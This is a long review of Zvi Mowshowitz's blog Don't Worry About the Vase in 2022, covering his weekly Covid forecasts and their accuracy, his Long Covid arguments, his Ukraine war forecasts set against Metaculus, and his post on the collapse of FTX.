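# Don't Worry About the Vase in 2022: from Covid updates to ChatGPT

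## The blog in 2022 and the end of its weekly Covid post

Don't Worry About the Vase is the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former tournament player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He publishes on Substack, a newsletter platform, and maintains an older WordPress site. Copies also appear on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk, where much of the discussion of his work takes place. For three years the blog's regular feature was a weekly round-up of Covid news with a forecast of the next week's US cases and deaths. The last one came out on 23 February 2023, as he was starting a numbered series on AI.

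In *Looking Back on Posts From 2022*, published that December, Zvi Mowshowitz described 2022 as his first year on Substack and the first in which he had the means to try to be "a public intellectual of sorts". He called the results mixed. In his most-read post of the year, he argued that rules on children's car seats discourage people from having another child. That post, and another against a 1906 law on foreign dredging ships, pushed him towards founding Balsa Research, a policy group.

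### One week in January

The post of 6 January 2022 appeared while the Omicron variant was driving cases to records around the world. Mowshowitz began by reassuring readers that, although the next few weeks would be hard on hospitals and lonely for anyone trying to avoid infection, "this is nothing" compared with March 2020. In a three-line summary, he wrote that cases would stay at record levels for a few weeks, that hospitals were holding and deaths were strangely low, and that sick people should get a negative test before leaving isolation, whatever the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, advised.

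The post next compared Mowshowitz's forecast from the week before, 3.5 million cases and 10,800 deaths, with the actual counts of 3.57 million and 8,814. He called the case forecast a "random bullseye" and the death forecast a big miss. Deaths trail cases by weeks, and he had thought that few of the earlier infections were Omicron, the milder variant. The only explanation he could find for so few deaths was that Omicron had taken over sooner than he had believed. For the following week he forecast 6 million cases and 9,700 deaths.

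The rest of the post was many times longer and covered the week's events under headings. On vaccine mandates, he thanked the French president for admitting that the aim was to make life unpleasant for the unvaccinated, but opposed the policy. He objected to New York's rules for rationing Paxlovid, an antiviral pill then in short supply, because they counted race as a risk factor. He thought remote schooling was worse for children than either in-person school or no school at all. Under the heading "Ministry of Truth" he tried to track down the tweets for which Twitter had banned the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. He thought one of them was plainly dangerous misinformation, but the published case against the last one did not persuade him.

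Much of this is opinion about linked sources, but some of it is Mowshowitz's own analysis. For example, he estimated what share of hospital patients with Covid were there because of it. About 15.5% of patients admitted for Covid were on ventilators, against 7.5% of all patients who had the virus. If nobody admitted for something else needs a ventilator, dividing the second figure by the first gives the share admitted for Covid, which is a little under half. The same calculation on older figures gave about 70%. He noted the drop, then quoted another source that put the current share at 67%, and said he could not reconcile the two current estimates.

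### Scoring the forecasts

An accurate forecast is impressive only if a simpler method would have missed. The simplest is to guess that next week will match this week, and that guess is easy to reconstruct because Mowshowitz printed the week-on-week change beside each result. In the January post, cases had risen 96% to 3.57 million, so the previous week had 3.57 / 1.96 = 1.82 million. Guessing no change would have missed by 1.75 million cases, while Mowshowitz missed by 70,000. But deaths had risen just 2%, from about 8,640, so Mowshowitz's miss of almost 2,000 was much worse than the error of under 200 from guessing no change.

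In the final post of February 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz reported 210,000 cases and 2,396 deaths. He had forecast 210,000 and 2,625, which was closer on both counts than assuming no change from the previous week's figures of about 223,000 and 2,820.

His record in between was uneven. In *Covid 7/21/22* (2022) he reported 2,453 deaths after forecasting 2,450. In *Covid 9/15/22* (2022) cases had fallen 14% after he forecast a 9% rise, and he could think of no reporting quirk that would explain the miss. His worst miss on deaths came in April, when he expected 3,900 and the states reported 2,402, with several reporting none over Easter. He forecast too many cases in *Covid 5/26/22* (2022) and slightly too few in *Covid 10/13/22* (2022).

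He also had to correct the counts themselves. In *Covid 6/9/22* (2022), he halved Florida's figures because the state reported every two weeks, and subtracted 400 deaths from North Carolina's total as an obvious backlog. The lazy guesses below are calculated from each result and its percentage change. They are approximate because such corrections sometimes changed the previous week's figure too.

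| Date of post | Cases: forecast | Cases: result | Cases: same as last week | Deaths: forecast | Deaths: result | Deaths: same as last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Jan 2022 | 3.5m | 3.57m | 1.82m | 10,800 | 8,814 | 8,640 |
| 17 Mar 2022 | 170k | 190k | 226k | 7,050 | 8,609 | 9,160 |
| 21 Apr 2022 | 250k | 232k | 223k | 3,900 | 2,402 | 4,370 |
| 26 May 2022 | 700k | 643k | 601k | 2,100 | 2,337 | 2,000 |
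| 9 Jun 2022 | 675k | 658k | 615k | 2,400 | 2,220 | 2,000 |
| 21 Jul 2022 | 750k | 770k | 740k | 2,450 | 2,453 | 2,890 |
| 15 Sep 2022 | 490k | 389k | 452k | 3,000 | 2,878 | 2,740 |
| 13 Oct 2022 | 221k | 234k | 269k | 2,300 | 2,460 | 2,800 |
| 22 Dec 2022 | 435k | 427k | 392k | 2,900 | 2,679 | 2,600 |
| 23 Feb 2023 | 210k | 210k | 223k | 2,625 | 2,396 | 2,820 |

These ten weeks are a non-random sample from about sixty. Mowshowitz came closer than the lazy guess in seven of the ten weeks for cases, and also in seven for deaths. His median error for cases was about 4% of the actual number, compared with 7% for the lazy guess. For deaths it was about 9% compared with 12%, a small difference given only ten weeks of data.

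A stronger baseline is to assume that the previous week's percentage change will repeat. For mid-March, that gives about 154,000 cases and 7,300 deaths. Mowshowitz predicted 170,000 cases and 7,050 deaths, and the actual figures were 190,000 and 8,609. His forecast was closer on cases, but the baseline was slightly closer on deaths.

The perfect forecast in the last week depended on a correction Mowshowitz made to the data. Arizona had reported 23,000 cases, which he took for a backlog and cut to 4,000. Without that change, the national count was 229,000, and the lazy guess of 223,000 was closer than his forecast. The correction was sensible and he disclosed it, but he was scoring himself against figures he had edited. He also gave single numbers without ranges, so his forecasts don't show how sure he was. He occasionally described his uncertainty in words, as in October, when he warned that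 it was greater than in the weeks before.

### Long Covid

By then, the question that mattered most to many readers was Long Covid, meaning symptoms that persist for months after an infection. It had no weekly count, and estimates of how common it was varied enormously. In the January post, Mowshowitz had focused on a large French survey. People who believed they had had Covid reported more lasting symptoms, but the only symptom more common among people whose blood tests showed a past infection was a lost sense of smell, which they were about three times as likely to report. The researchers cautioned that they could not tell whether the belief led to the symptoms or the symptoms led to the belief. Mowshowitz moved "quite a bit" towards the view that people were mostly blaming Covid for other health problems.

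He set out his full case in February, in "The Long Long Covid Post". He wrote that Long Covid is real but less common than many fear, and that many who report it attribute their symptoms to Covid whether or not they ever caught it. *TheZvi on Long Covid* (2022), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced his opening conclusions and recommended the piece.

His practical advice depends on the premise that the risk of Long Covid rises with the severity of the original illness. If so, someone who never noticed the infection runs very little risk, vaccination protects well though not completely, children have almost nothing to fear, and Omicron is less of a threat than Delta. These reassurances would not hold if mild infections did lasting damage at anything like the rate of severe ones.

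Mowshowitz returned to Long Covid throughout the year. In July he argued that if it were disabling workers in huge numbers, the economy would show more damage than it did. This is a fair reply to the largest claims, but a condition that disabled one worker in several hundred would be hard to find in national statistics, so the argument is weak against modest claims. In *Covid 10/13/22* he complained that yet another study lacked adequate controls and that 96% of its subjects were unvaccinated, so its results were weak evidence about vaccinated people. He also dismissed an official figure that put Long Covid at 7.2% of Americans, saying the definition was loose enough to include him.

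Not everyone felt able to return to normal life as Mowshowitz had. One LessWrong reader, who had seen conflicting claims since February, asked whether the conclusions still held. Another reader took Mowshowitz's answer to mean that he had stopped following the evidence closely because even a much higher risk would not change how he lived. If that reader was right, Mowshowitz's later silence on a new study does not mean that he had checked it and found it weak.

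By December Zvi was somewhat less worried still. He cited several recent studies with better controls and a year in which nothing very alarming had turned up, which made the unlikely but frightening scenarios even less likely. He stood by the structure of his argument but regretted saying too little about the lasting harm that other infections do.

### A retraction, and what readers objected to

He withdrew one post from 2022. It was about a randomized trial of colonoscopies, almost certainly the one published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 9 October. According to Science News' *A study questioning colonoscopy screening’s benefits has big caveats*, this was the first randomized trial of the procedure. The researchers compared people they had invited to have a colonoscopy with people they had not, and found an 18% lower risk of colorectal cancer after ten years in the invited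 group. The result is easy to misread because the invited group includes people who never had the colonoscopy, so the figure understates the benefit to those who did.

Mowshowitz blamed the way he had worked, without saying which step of his analysis had failed. He wrote that he knew little of the field, that the conclusions were important, and that he had not looked hard enough for feedback from the right people. When nobody pointed out a problem, he took that as stronger evidence than it was. He thought only a completely new analysis could save the post, and he did not expect to write one. In the same review he worried that he was changing his mind too rarely, "on matters both great and small".

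Some of his readers had been raising similar concerns. A regular reader commented on the January post that the useful parts were the status updates, the rundowns of evidence and the predictions, but that the accounts of foolish policies had become repetitive. Others liked the posts as they were. In October, one reader found several points too cryptic and asked for explanations or links. Another, who had stopped thinking about Covid all the time, could no longer follow the article.

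A third caught a plain error. Mowshowitz had ruled out Oktoberfest in one line as the cause of Germany's rising cases because there had been no such bump the year before, but the previous year's Oktoberfest had been cancelled. The final post has another error. Beside a chart of death rates, he declared that Covid was "irrelevant" as a cause of death for anyone vaccinated. A reader pointed out that people already close to dying are less likely to get a vaccine, which raises the death rate among the unvaccinated whether or not the vaccine works. The reader did not think this explained the whole gap, but thought Mowshowitz had concluded too much from the chart.

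Mowshowitz did sometimes answer critical comments. In September a commenter accused him of "punching down" on disabled people who wanted masks kept on New York's subway, and argued that masks were a minor burden that would let them travel safely. Mowshowitz quoted the comment at length in *Covid 9/15/22* as proof that some people wanted permanent restrictions. He did not weigh the burden of wearing a mask against the risk to someone with a weak immune system, which was the commenter's point. In the same passage, though, he conceded that earlier in the pandemic he had been too dismissive of the danger that emergency measures would outlast their purpose, and had given it too little weight when judging which measures were worthwhile.

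Zvi's general defence, in the January post, was that he pulled together many sources and showed his reasoning, so that readers could check both. He estimated that perhaps a quarter of users clicked even one link in a giant post, though a LessWrong reader warned that this figure probably counts people who glanced at the page and left. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the audience took his summaries on trust.

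### How the series ended

The Covid posts shrank long before they stopped. By 10 March 2022, Mowshowitz was writing that normal life was returning and that people could scroll anxiously through news of the invasion of Ukraine instead. That month, LessWrong's moderators stopped promoting the series to the forum's front page because most people no longer needed it for practical decisions, and Mowshowitz called the change reasonable.

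The next week's post covered BA.2, an offshoot of Omicron that Mowshowitz estimated was about 25% more infectious than the original. He correctly expected a bump or perhaps a wave in cases, but no general return of restrictions. By his tallies, weekly cases rose from 190,000 in mid-March to 770,000 in late July. Yet a judge struck down the mask rule for public transport in April, and by September Mowshowitz was describing a country living with the virus and taking almost no precautions.

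He was wrong about China. In the same March post, he declared that its effort to contain Omicron had failed and gave single-digit odds that it would hold the virus back and keep its zero-Covid policy. The policy lasted until December, and he was still describing life under it in September and October.

He first hinted at the future of the series in late May, when he wrote in *Covid 5/26/22* that he kept doing the posts because Covid still existed, and that ideally they would "keep slowly getting shorter". In *Covid 7/14/22* he called the update "inessential". A week later, in *Covid 7/21/22*, he said the posts were slowly becoming "only somewhat about Covid" and put the share of other material at around 25%, with more to come. By mid-September there was so little news that he opened with a personal anecdote. In October he split the digest into one post for Covid and another for everything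 else. When infections surged in China at the end of the year, he moved that story into separate posts too, and by 22 December he had reached the fourth. He set no end date for the series in any of these remarks.

The weekly Covid posts had also been losing readers. On LessWrong, the 6 January post drew 21 comments, the 13 October post seven and the 22 December post two, though losing their place on the front page must account for part of the fall. Mowshowitz's review of the year listed only one weekly Covid post among his twenty most-read pieces. It was the 30 June post on updating the vaccines, and he attributed its success to a link from elsewhere. Posts on ChatGPT and the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX ranked second and third, and the Long Covid post ranked sixth.

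Free subscriptions grew steadily, but Zvi reported revenue from paid ones as "flat at a low level" and had given up on it as the main way to fund the blog. He was most disappointed by how much of the year's work was "clearly ephemeral". He had written long posts on passing events and few that anyone would need later. He was not sure this was a mistake, since fewer people would have read lasting posts, and hardly anyone goes back to old posts of either kind. His solution was to separate the two kinds sharply. The weekly Covid digest had depended on what he calls a speed premium, the extra value some posts have from appearing while events are still unfolding.

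Two months later the premium was gone. In the final post, Mowshowitz wrote that he had begun every update hoping for a week with nothing to report, and that the reports no longer helped anyone. He would stop searching for Covid news and write about it again only if something met a much higher standard. His other reason for stopping was AI, specifically the possibility that it would destroy "all value in the universe", a subject he said he would not have picked first. He gave no figures in his usual forecast for the next week and told readers to expect a slow decline. Many commenters thanked him, and one said the posts were still technically the best source of Covid information they had, but that they had stopped reading them.

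## The Ukraine war posts and their forecasts

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Mowshowitz published *Ukraine Post #1* four days later, and the series reached its eleventh post by late April. He began with forecasts rather than news of the fighting because, by his own account, he was no expert, the speed premium was "super high", and forecasting sites already had numbers on many of the questions people were asking. He could publish a brief survey of those numbers right away.

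Zvi wrote that he tried to supply enough Covid news that readers needed no other source, but he made no such promise on Ukraine and asked them not to rely on him. He had reason to be cautious, because earlier that month he had put the chance of an invasion at 30%, while Metaculus, the site he was about to criticise, had started February at 49%.

### Slow numbers and missing markets

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines these into one community figure and awards forecasters points. Mowshowitz called both systems "markets", and a reader later complained that this was misleading.

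Mowshowitz thought Metaculus updated too slowly to forecast a war. The community forecast includes estimates entered days earlier, so it responds to news only as users return to update theirs or new users add their own, and users had little reason to return. When he entered some forecasts himself, he felt "supremely anchored" to the existing numbers and doubted he would go back to update his own. He suspected that many others were copying the median. To correct for this, he considered comparing the spread of forecasts with the previous day's and ignoring new users whose forecasts were close to the existing figure.

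Mowshowitz somewhat overstated the problem, since Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had posted a similar round-up a few hours after Mowshowitz's. In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), he found the weighting formula slightly better than a plain average but not good enough to remove the lag. By mid-March Mowshowitz also objected that Metaculus rewards participation, so anyone who wants to compete has to answer questions they know nothing about. He thought those answers were mostly noise that made the combined forecast harder to move.

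Real money ought to make prediction markets more accurate, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. But Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, had no markets on the war. Polymarket had a handful. The only one Mowshowitz thought important was on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would still be president of Ukraine on 22 April, and its odds were close to even.

Betting real money doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. A smaller site, Insight Prediction, had run a real-money market on the invasion, with nearly $400,000 in trades. In *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), Alexander quoted the founder's apology for the market's performance. Its probability of an invasion was only 78% on the eve of the war, and at one point had been far below Metaculus's. One large trader had bought most of the "No" shares, and nobody else had bet enough to move the price back.

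Mowshowitz ended the first post with about forty questions he wanted real-money markets to ask. They fall into four groups:

- Escalation: whether a NATO country invokes Article 5, the alliance's mutual-defence clause, whether a nuclear weapon detonates in Europe, and whether Russia uses chemical or biological weapons.
- The course of the war: which cities and how much territory Russia holds, whether Putin and Zelenskyy stay in office, and whether the two sides agree a ceasefire.
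- Sanctions: whether the Russian central bank's assets stay frozen, whether Russia sells gas to Europe, and even whether its football team can play international matches.
- Responses elsewhere: new nuclear power plants, asylum for Russian deserters, the number of refugees, and NATO membership for Finland and Sweden.

Zvi Mowshowitz wanted markets on escalation first, because it bears on whether people should relocate. He admitted that markets are terrible at telling a 1% risk from a 3% one, partly because traders have to tie up their money for so long, but he thought a sudden rise in the price would still serve as a warning. A commenter replied that betting against nuclear war is always correct, since if war came the losers would be dead and unable to pay. This also makes the price a weaker warning, unless traders expect to sell their contracts before a war starts.

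### Twelve forecasts against Metaculus

Mowshowitz went through the Metaculus list and gave his own probability for most questions. The Brier score rates each such forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Question | Metaculus | Mowshowitz | Outcome | Brier: Metaculus | Brier: Mowshowitz |
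|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv falls by 1 April 2022 | 69% | 55% | No | 0.476 | 0.303 |
| Putin is president on 1 February 2023 | 75% | 70% | Yes | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| Ukraine joins Russia and Belarus in their Union State by 2023 | 20% | 15% | No | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| Germany has a working nuclear plant on 1 June 2023 | 55% | 50% | No | 0.303 | 0.250 |
| Russia loses its UN Security Council seat by 2024 | 2% | 1% | No | 0.000 | 0.000 |
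| Russia invades another country in 2022 | 10% | 20% | No | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Three European countries stop buying Russian gas | 65% | 60% | Yes | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| Russia recognises Transnistria in 2022 | 35% | 25% | No | 0.123 | 0.063 |
| Russia annexes Transnistria in 2022 | 11% | 10% | No | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Five million refugees leave Ukraine | 32% | 40% | Yes | 0.462 | 0.360 |
| NATO invokes Article 5 by 31 March 2022 | 3% | 4% | No | 0.001 | 0.002 |
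| Brent oil passes $140 before May 2022 | 23% | 14% | No | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| Average | | | | 0.139 | 0.110 |

The Kyiv outcome comes from Metaculus, which resolved *Will Kyiv be under Russian control before 2023?* to No. Mowshowitz's late April update listed the gas and refugee questions as settled Yes. Putin was still in charge when *Fireside Friday, September 1, 2023* (2023), a post on a historian's blog, discussed his peace terms. The other outcomes are public knowledge, as Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023, Brent peaked just short of $140 in March 2022, and none of the other events happened by its deadline.

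The table leaves out questions without a clear answer. Metaculus gave a 28% chance that the war would kill at least 100,000 people, and Mowshowitz gave 37%, but the answer depends on whose count one accepts. Another question, on Russian cyberattacks, depended on whether the US government chose to blame Moscow.

Mowshowitz did better than Metaculus overall and was closer on eight of the twelve questions. But the Kyiv question accounts for half of the total gap, and the refugee question for almost another third. Without those two, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.066 for him and 0.073 for Metaculus. He also saw Metaculus's forecasts before making his own, so the comparison shows only that his adjustments helped a little.

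His entries also did not always match his beliefs. He thought 15% was right for the Union State but did not want to "mess further" with the figure. On another Russian invasion, he entered 20% but said he would pay only up to 15% in an ordinary market. He stayed near the existing 65% on Russian gas, although his gut feeling was that three countries would not give it up, and this made his error smaller.

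Leaving out one question makes Mowshowitz's record look better. Metaculus gave Russia a 69% chance of controlling at least three of six big cities by June, and he wrote that this should be "substantially higher", without naming a number. Russia controlled only two, Kherson and Mariupol. He would still be ahead if that question were counted, unless his unstated figure was above about 90%.

His best forecast, on Kyiv, was not unusual either. Manifold, a play-money site he had dismissed as "a mess", had a very similar question at 54% that day, almost the same as his own number. A Manifold staff member replied under the post, asking what was wrong with the site and offering to set up markets on all his questions.

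### The steady fall of the Kyiv forecast

By 14 March the Metaculus forecast for Kyiv had dropped from 69% to 14%, falling almost every day. Alexander found this suspicious. If a price falls predictably, traders should bet on further falls until the pattern disappears. Slow averaging might explain the decline on Metaculus, but Polymarket's question on Zelenskyy fell the same way, and Polymarket doesn't average forecasts. He considered whether Ukraine had had a run of lucky days, whether people had gradually discovered that Russia was weak, whether forecasters had updated too little, and whether Ukrainian propaganda had led them to update too much.

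A reader answered with the example of a radioactive atom. The chance that it decays before a fixed date falls steadily for as long as it survives, but it has a small chance each day of decaying, which would send the forecast to 100%. The expected change is zero, so the forecast can fall on most days without anyone having made a mistake.

Mowshowitz made much the same point in his fourth post, writing that each day Kyiv held left less time for it to fall and was evidence that it could hold longer. He added that Russia seemed to be shifting its effort towards the Donbas region in the east. He still thought 14% was too high, and the real-money price was 9%.

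Neither blogger calculated how much of the drop the passing of time could explain, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume Kyiv faced the same risk on each of the 32 days from 28 February to 1 April. A 69% chance of falling leaves a 31% chance of holding out, so the daily chance of holding out was 0.31^(1/32), or about 96.4%. After Kyiv had held out for 14 days, 18 remained, and the chance of falling in that time was 1 − 0.964^18, or about 48%. The Metaculus forecast was 14%. On that assumption, the passing of time explains about 21 points of the 55-point drop, and news explains the other 34.

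The assumption of equal daily risk matters because many people had expected the city to fall quickly. But the passage of time would explain the whole drop only if forecasters had placed about 93% of the risk in the first two weeks, so it answers only part of Alexander's puzzle. News should move forecasts in both directions. Two weeks of news moving them the same way could mean that forecasters were slow to update or that Russia kept doing worse than anyone could reasonably have expected, and one question isn't enough to tell which.

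Mowshowitz found better evidence that the forecasts were slow to update by comparing questions. The six-city forecast had moved only from 71% to 70%, while Kyiv's had collapsed. He reasoned that Lviv would not fall unless the others did, that Odesa looked hard to take, and that Kherson and Mariupol were likely to fall, so the answer now depended on Kharkiv. Yet the forecast that Kharkiv would fall had dropped only from 80% to 72%. He said he could not reconcile this with what had happened at Kyiv, and that Kharkiv's was the forecast to bet against. A week later the six-city forecast was 53%, and by the end of March it was 7%.

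### Putin's chances

The same kind of reasoning misled Mowshowitz about Putin. In mid-March he noted that Metaculus had initially given Kyiv about a 70% chance of falling and Putin about an 80% chance of keeping power. If Putin had a 95% chance of keeping power should Kyiv fall, those figures implied a 45% chance if it didn't (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%). The chance of Kyiv falling that year had since dropped to 45%, which by the same formula gave Putin a 68% chance of keeping power. Metaculus still had him at 80%, which Mowshowitz concluded was somewhat too high.

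Two weeks later the Kyiv forecast was down to 9%, for which the formula gives roughly 50%. Metaculus gave Putin an 81% chance of staying in power. Mowshowitz wrote, "I do not buy it," and pointed out that Polymarket's price was lower, at 73%, but Putin stayed in power.

A reader offered a good explanation. Part of the danger to Putin had been that he would be overthrown quickly after a failed assault on Kyiv. Each week that passed without this made him more likely to stay in power, which offset the bad news from the front. Mowshowitz had made the same argument about Kyiv. He had considered it for Putin too, but did not believe it could matter much so early.

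### Following the war on Twitter

Zvi relied on Twitter for news of the fighting, and wrote in *How To Best Use Twitter* that he knew of no other practical way to follow events in real time. He found newspapers too slow, and on television he rated only Bloomberg for economics and the BBC for general coverage. He read Twitter through Tweetdeck, a free program that shows posts in columns without Twitter's ranking, which hides some posts and repeats others. Each column followed a list of accounts on one subject, ideally 20 to 100 accounts. His own war list was not ready, so he mainly used two lists made by other people, one of them by the economics writer Noah Smith.

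He knew this gave him a one-sided picture. Almost everyone he could read wanted Ukraine to win, and he wrote that it was nearly impossible to assemble a feed without direct appeals for help. To compensate, he looked for people who were visibly trying to work out what was going on. He thought they had little reason to fake that effort, since the audience for such work is small and would notice.

That is a reasonable test for deliberate deception, but it is much less useful for catching mistakes by honest observers who share the same hopes and see the same videos. A commenter also disputed the claim that there was no alternative, saying that both Ukrainians and Russians used the messaging app Telegram as their main source of live information. Its channels are hard to find, and English readers need to have them translated.

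### The longer view, and stopping

In the eleventh post, in late April, Mowshowitz tried to turn separate Metaculus forecasts into scenarios for the start of 2024 that added up to 100%: 5% for total Russian victory, 65% for Russia keeping land beyond Crimea and the Donbas, 19% for Russia keeping the Donbas but nothing more, and 11% for Ukraine retaking the Donbas. He thought the 19% was too low. To make sense of the 65%, he assumed that much of it covered Russia keeping some tiny strip of land.

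Russia kept far more than that. Putin annexed four Ukrainian provinces that autumn, including Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, though *Fireside Friday, September 1, 2023* notes that he controlled none of them fully and had since lost ground. Mowshowitz had doubted that Russia could hold its land corridor to Crimea for so long, but it did. He had also called a Ukrainian recovery of the Donbas "highly plausible", but it did not happen.

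He did better when he doubted that formal agreements would be made. Metaculus gave a 60% chance of a ceasefire or peace agreement by the end of 2022, which he called optimistic. It also gave a 55% chance that Ukraine would formally promise to stay out of NATO, which he could not see happening outside a peace deal. Neither happened. He also doubted that Ukraine would formally give up any territory, and it did not. His errors were mostly about the battlefield, where he expected too much of Ukraine, possibly because of his sources on Twitter.

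He thought that if the war mostly ended, it would probably wind down unofficially, because Russia could not officially agree to a ceasefire for internal reasons. In October 2024, Lough (2024), writing for the think tank Chatham House, judged that Russia appeared equipped and motivated to fight for several more years if necessary. ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, recorded in its *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) that Russian troops took another settlement south of the city of Zaporizhzhia in April 2026.

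Mowshowitz was losing interest when he wrote the eleventh post. He had at first felt pressure to check the news every few hours, then daily, and by then only every several days. He called the post "inessential" and said it would probably be his last on the war for a few weeks. Readers had shown interest early on. *Ukraine Post #2* (2022) drew 55 comments on LessWrong, more than twice as many as the Covid post of 6 January.

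At the end of the year, Zvi was happy that he had covered the war early and stopped once events became slower and clearer. He wrote that if there were ten of him, one could have stayed on the subject. His only regret was tying the Twitter guide, his fourth most-read post of 2022, so closely to the war that it quickly became dated. Stopping made sense for one person with limited time, but the war was less clear in April than he thought. The annexations, which changed what any peace deal would have to settle, were still five months away.

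## The post on the collapse of FTX

Mowshowitz knew much more about cryptocurrency than about the war in Ukraine, which he had written about as an outsider. He had traded cryptocurrency professionally in 2018, and before that he had worked at the trading firm Jane Street with Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the crypto exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Six days later Mowshowitz published "Sadly, FTX", a very long post on what had happened and who was to blame.

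FTX held its customers' money and crypto while they traded. Bankman-Fried also owned Alameda Research, a firm that traded for its own profit and was FTX's first customer. FTX issued a token called FTT and promised to spend part of its profits buying tokens back, which made FTT something like a non-voting share in the exchange. Alameda owned a lot of FTT and borrowed against it. If traders lost faith in FTX, FTT's price would fall and Alameda might be unable to repay its lenders. FTX had secretly passed customers' money to Alameda, so if Alameda failed, FTX would be unable to repay its customers.

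### Publishing in the middle of the story

"Sadly, FTX" is a compilation post, which gathers scattered reports of an event and comments on them. It opens with a timeline of the collapse, which Mowshowitz retells in eight lines and then in three. He also gives the longer history, from Bankman-Fried's first trading job onwards, at three lengths. He then presents other people's explanations, his own views on ethics and blame, an index of twenty posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, and his thoughts on the future of crypto. Mowshowitz later described the post as "at least three posts in one" and said he had seen no other single place that told people what they needed to know.

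Mowshowitz expected to get things wrong, because new facts were coming out several times a day and the people at the centre of the story had lied, but he judged that a summary was now useful enough to publish despite its errors. He apologised in advance, promised to correct mistakes as he or others found them, and asked people to read the web page because he could not update the emailed copy. He attached warnings to some of his guesses, such as his estimate that FTX and Alameda's hard-to-sell investments were worth $3–4 billion "with wide error bars". The journalist Michael Lewis counted $4.4 billion in *Going Infinite*, his 2023 book on Bankman-Fried.

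Mowshowitz's trading experience helped him judge which parts of the story only fraud could explain. He remembered crypto in 2018 as full of easy profits, so Alameda's early success did not surprise him, and neither did its chaotic management.

But Mowshowitz did not tell readers of the 2022 post that he and Bankman-Fried had been colleagues. He disclosed this in October 2023, in a review of Lewis's book. When Bankman-Fried was leaving Jane Street, the two went for a walk, and Bankman-Fried said he was going to help run the Centre for Effective Altruism. The 2022 post had suggested that this job might have been a cover story for a crypto trade, but it did not mention that Mowshowitz was one of the people Bankman-Fried had told about the job.

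### From one-way bets to bankruptcy

Alameda began with arbitrage, buying Bitcoin in America and selling it in Japan, where the price was higher. Later it earned small margins by quoting prices to other traders. As competitors improved, these margins shrank. According to Mowshowitz, Alameda then turned to large bets that crypto would keep rising, with nothing to offset the losses if it fell. It financed these bets with loans that lenders could recall, and put much of the money into start-ups and other investments it could not sell quickly.

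In May 2022 TerraUSD, a coin designed to stay at one dollar, collapsed along with its sister token Luna. Several crypto firms failed, and lenders asked Alameda for their money back. Mowshowitz's best guess was that Bankman-Fried then used customers' deposits to cover the shortfall. FTX and Alameda also bailed out some of the failing firms. He thought they wanted to prevent forced sales of FTT, which would have brought down the token and Alameda with it.

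In early November someone leaked an Alameda balance sheet full of FTT. Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced he would sell more than $500 million of the token. FTX had given it to him as part of the price for buying back Binance's stake, which Mowshowitz found the most baffling decision in the whole affair. Alameda offered to buy Zhao's tokens at $22 each. As Lewis tells it, traders took the offer as a sign that Alameda badly needed the price to stay at $22, and they rushed to sell. Customers pulled about $5 billion out of FTX before it stopped paying withdrawals. Binance agreed to buy the exchange, looked at its books and backed out.

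Mowshowitz argued that all this was stupid even for someone with no ethics who valued every extra dollar equally. A crypto firm's income and credit already rise and fall with crypto prices, so borrowing to buy more crypto meant that a fall in prices would hurt its holdings, income and credit at the same time.

His account of the losses is weaker. He wrote that the two firms had lost over $15 billion, and recommended a list by the blogger Milky Eggs that came to $15.5 billion. But $4 billion of the list's total is the fall in FTT from $22 to $4, which is not missing cash. The group had created the token at no cost, and elsewhere in the post Mowshowitz ridiculed the group for counting such tokens at their market price.

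### What the courts found

Mowshowitz insisted that FTX was a fraud when some people were still calling it mismanagement. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Many, but not all, of the post's details also held up.

Mowshowitz wrote that FTX had sent Alameda about $10 billion of customers' money. That looks right, since a balance sheet in Lewis's book lists $10.2 billion of customer deposits at Alameda. He also wrote that customers had lost perhaps $15 billion, which was nearly double the judge's figure. At sentencing, as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026), the judge put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion.

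He also reported a "backdoor" that let Bankman-Fried move any funds unseen. At the trial, FTX co-founder Gary Wang described something narrower, though with much the same result for customers. On Bankman-Fried's instructions, Wang had changed the exchange's code so that Alameda, unlike other customers, could withdraw far more than it had deposited.

Mowshowitz was unsure when the taking of customer deposits began. He leaned towards 2022, after lenders recalled their loans, but thought it might have gone on from the start. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, alleged that it started when FTX opened in 2019. Adam Yedidia, a developer at FTX, testified that he resigned after learning that Alameda had repaid its lenders with customer deposits, according to courtroom reports collected by the blog Balloon Juice.

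He was probably wrong to presume that an insider was behind the hack that took hundreds of millions of dollars from FTX on the night of the bankruptcy. In January 2024 prosecutors charged three people, none of whom worked at FTX, over a scheme to hijack phone numbers. The indictment describes a theft of over $400 million from an unnamed company on the date of the hack, and press reports identified the company as FTX.

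Mowshowitz gave a "very very low probability" to Bankman-Fried raising the $8 billion he said he needed, and Bankman-Fried never raised it. Mowshowitz also thought crypto's fall of about 25% was too small for news this bad. Bitcoin reached its low within a week and had more than doubled by the end of 2023. He gave no odds on a prison sentence or on how much customers would get back.

Customers have recovered much more than seemed likely in 2022. A court approved the bankruptcy plan in October 2024, and payments began in February 2025. Most customers get nearly 120% of their claims under the plan, but it values each claim at November 2022 prices. Someone with one Bitcoin on FTX had a claim of about $16,900 and gets about $20,000, less than a third of Bitcoin's price when the court approved the plan.

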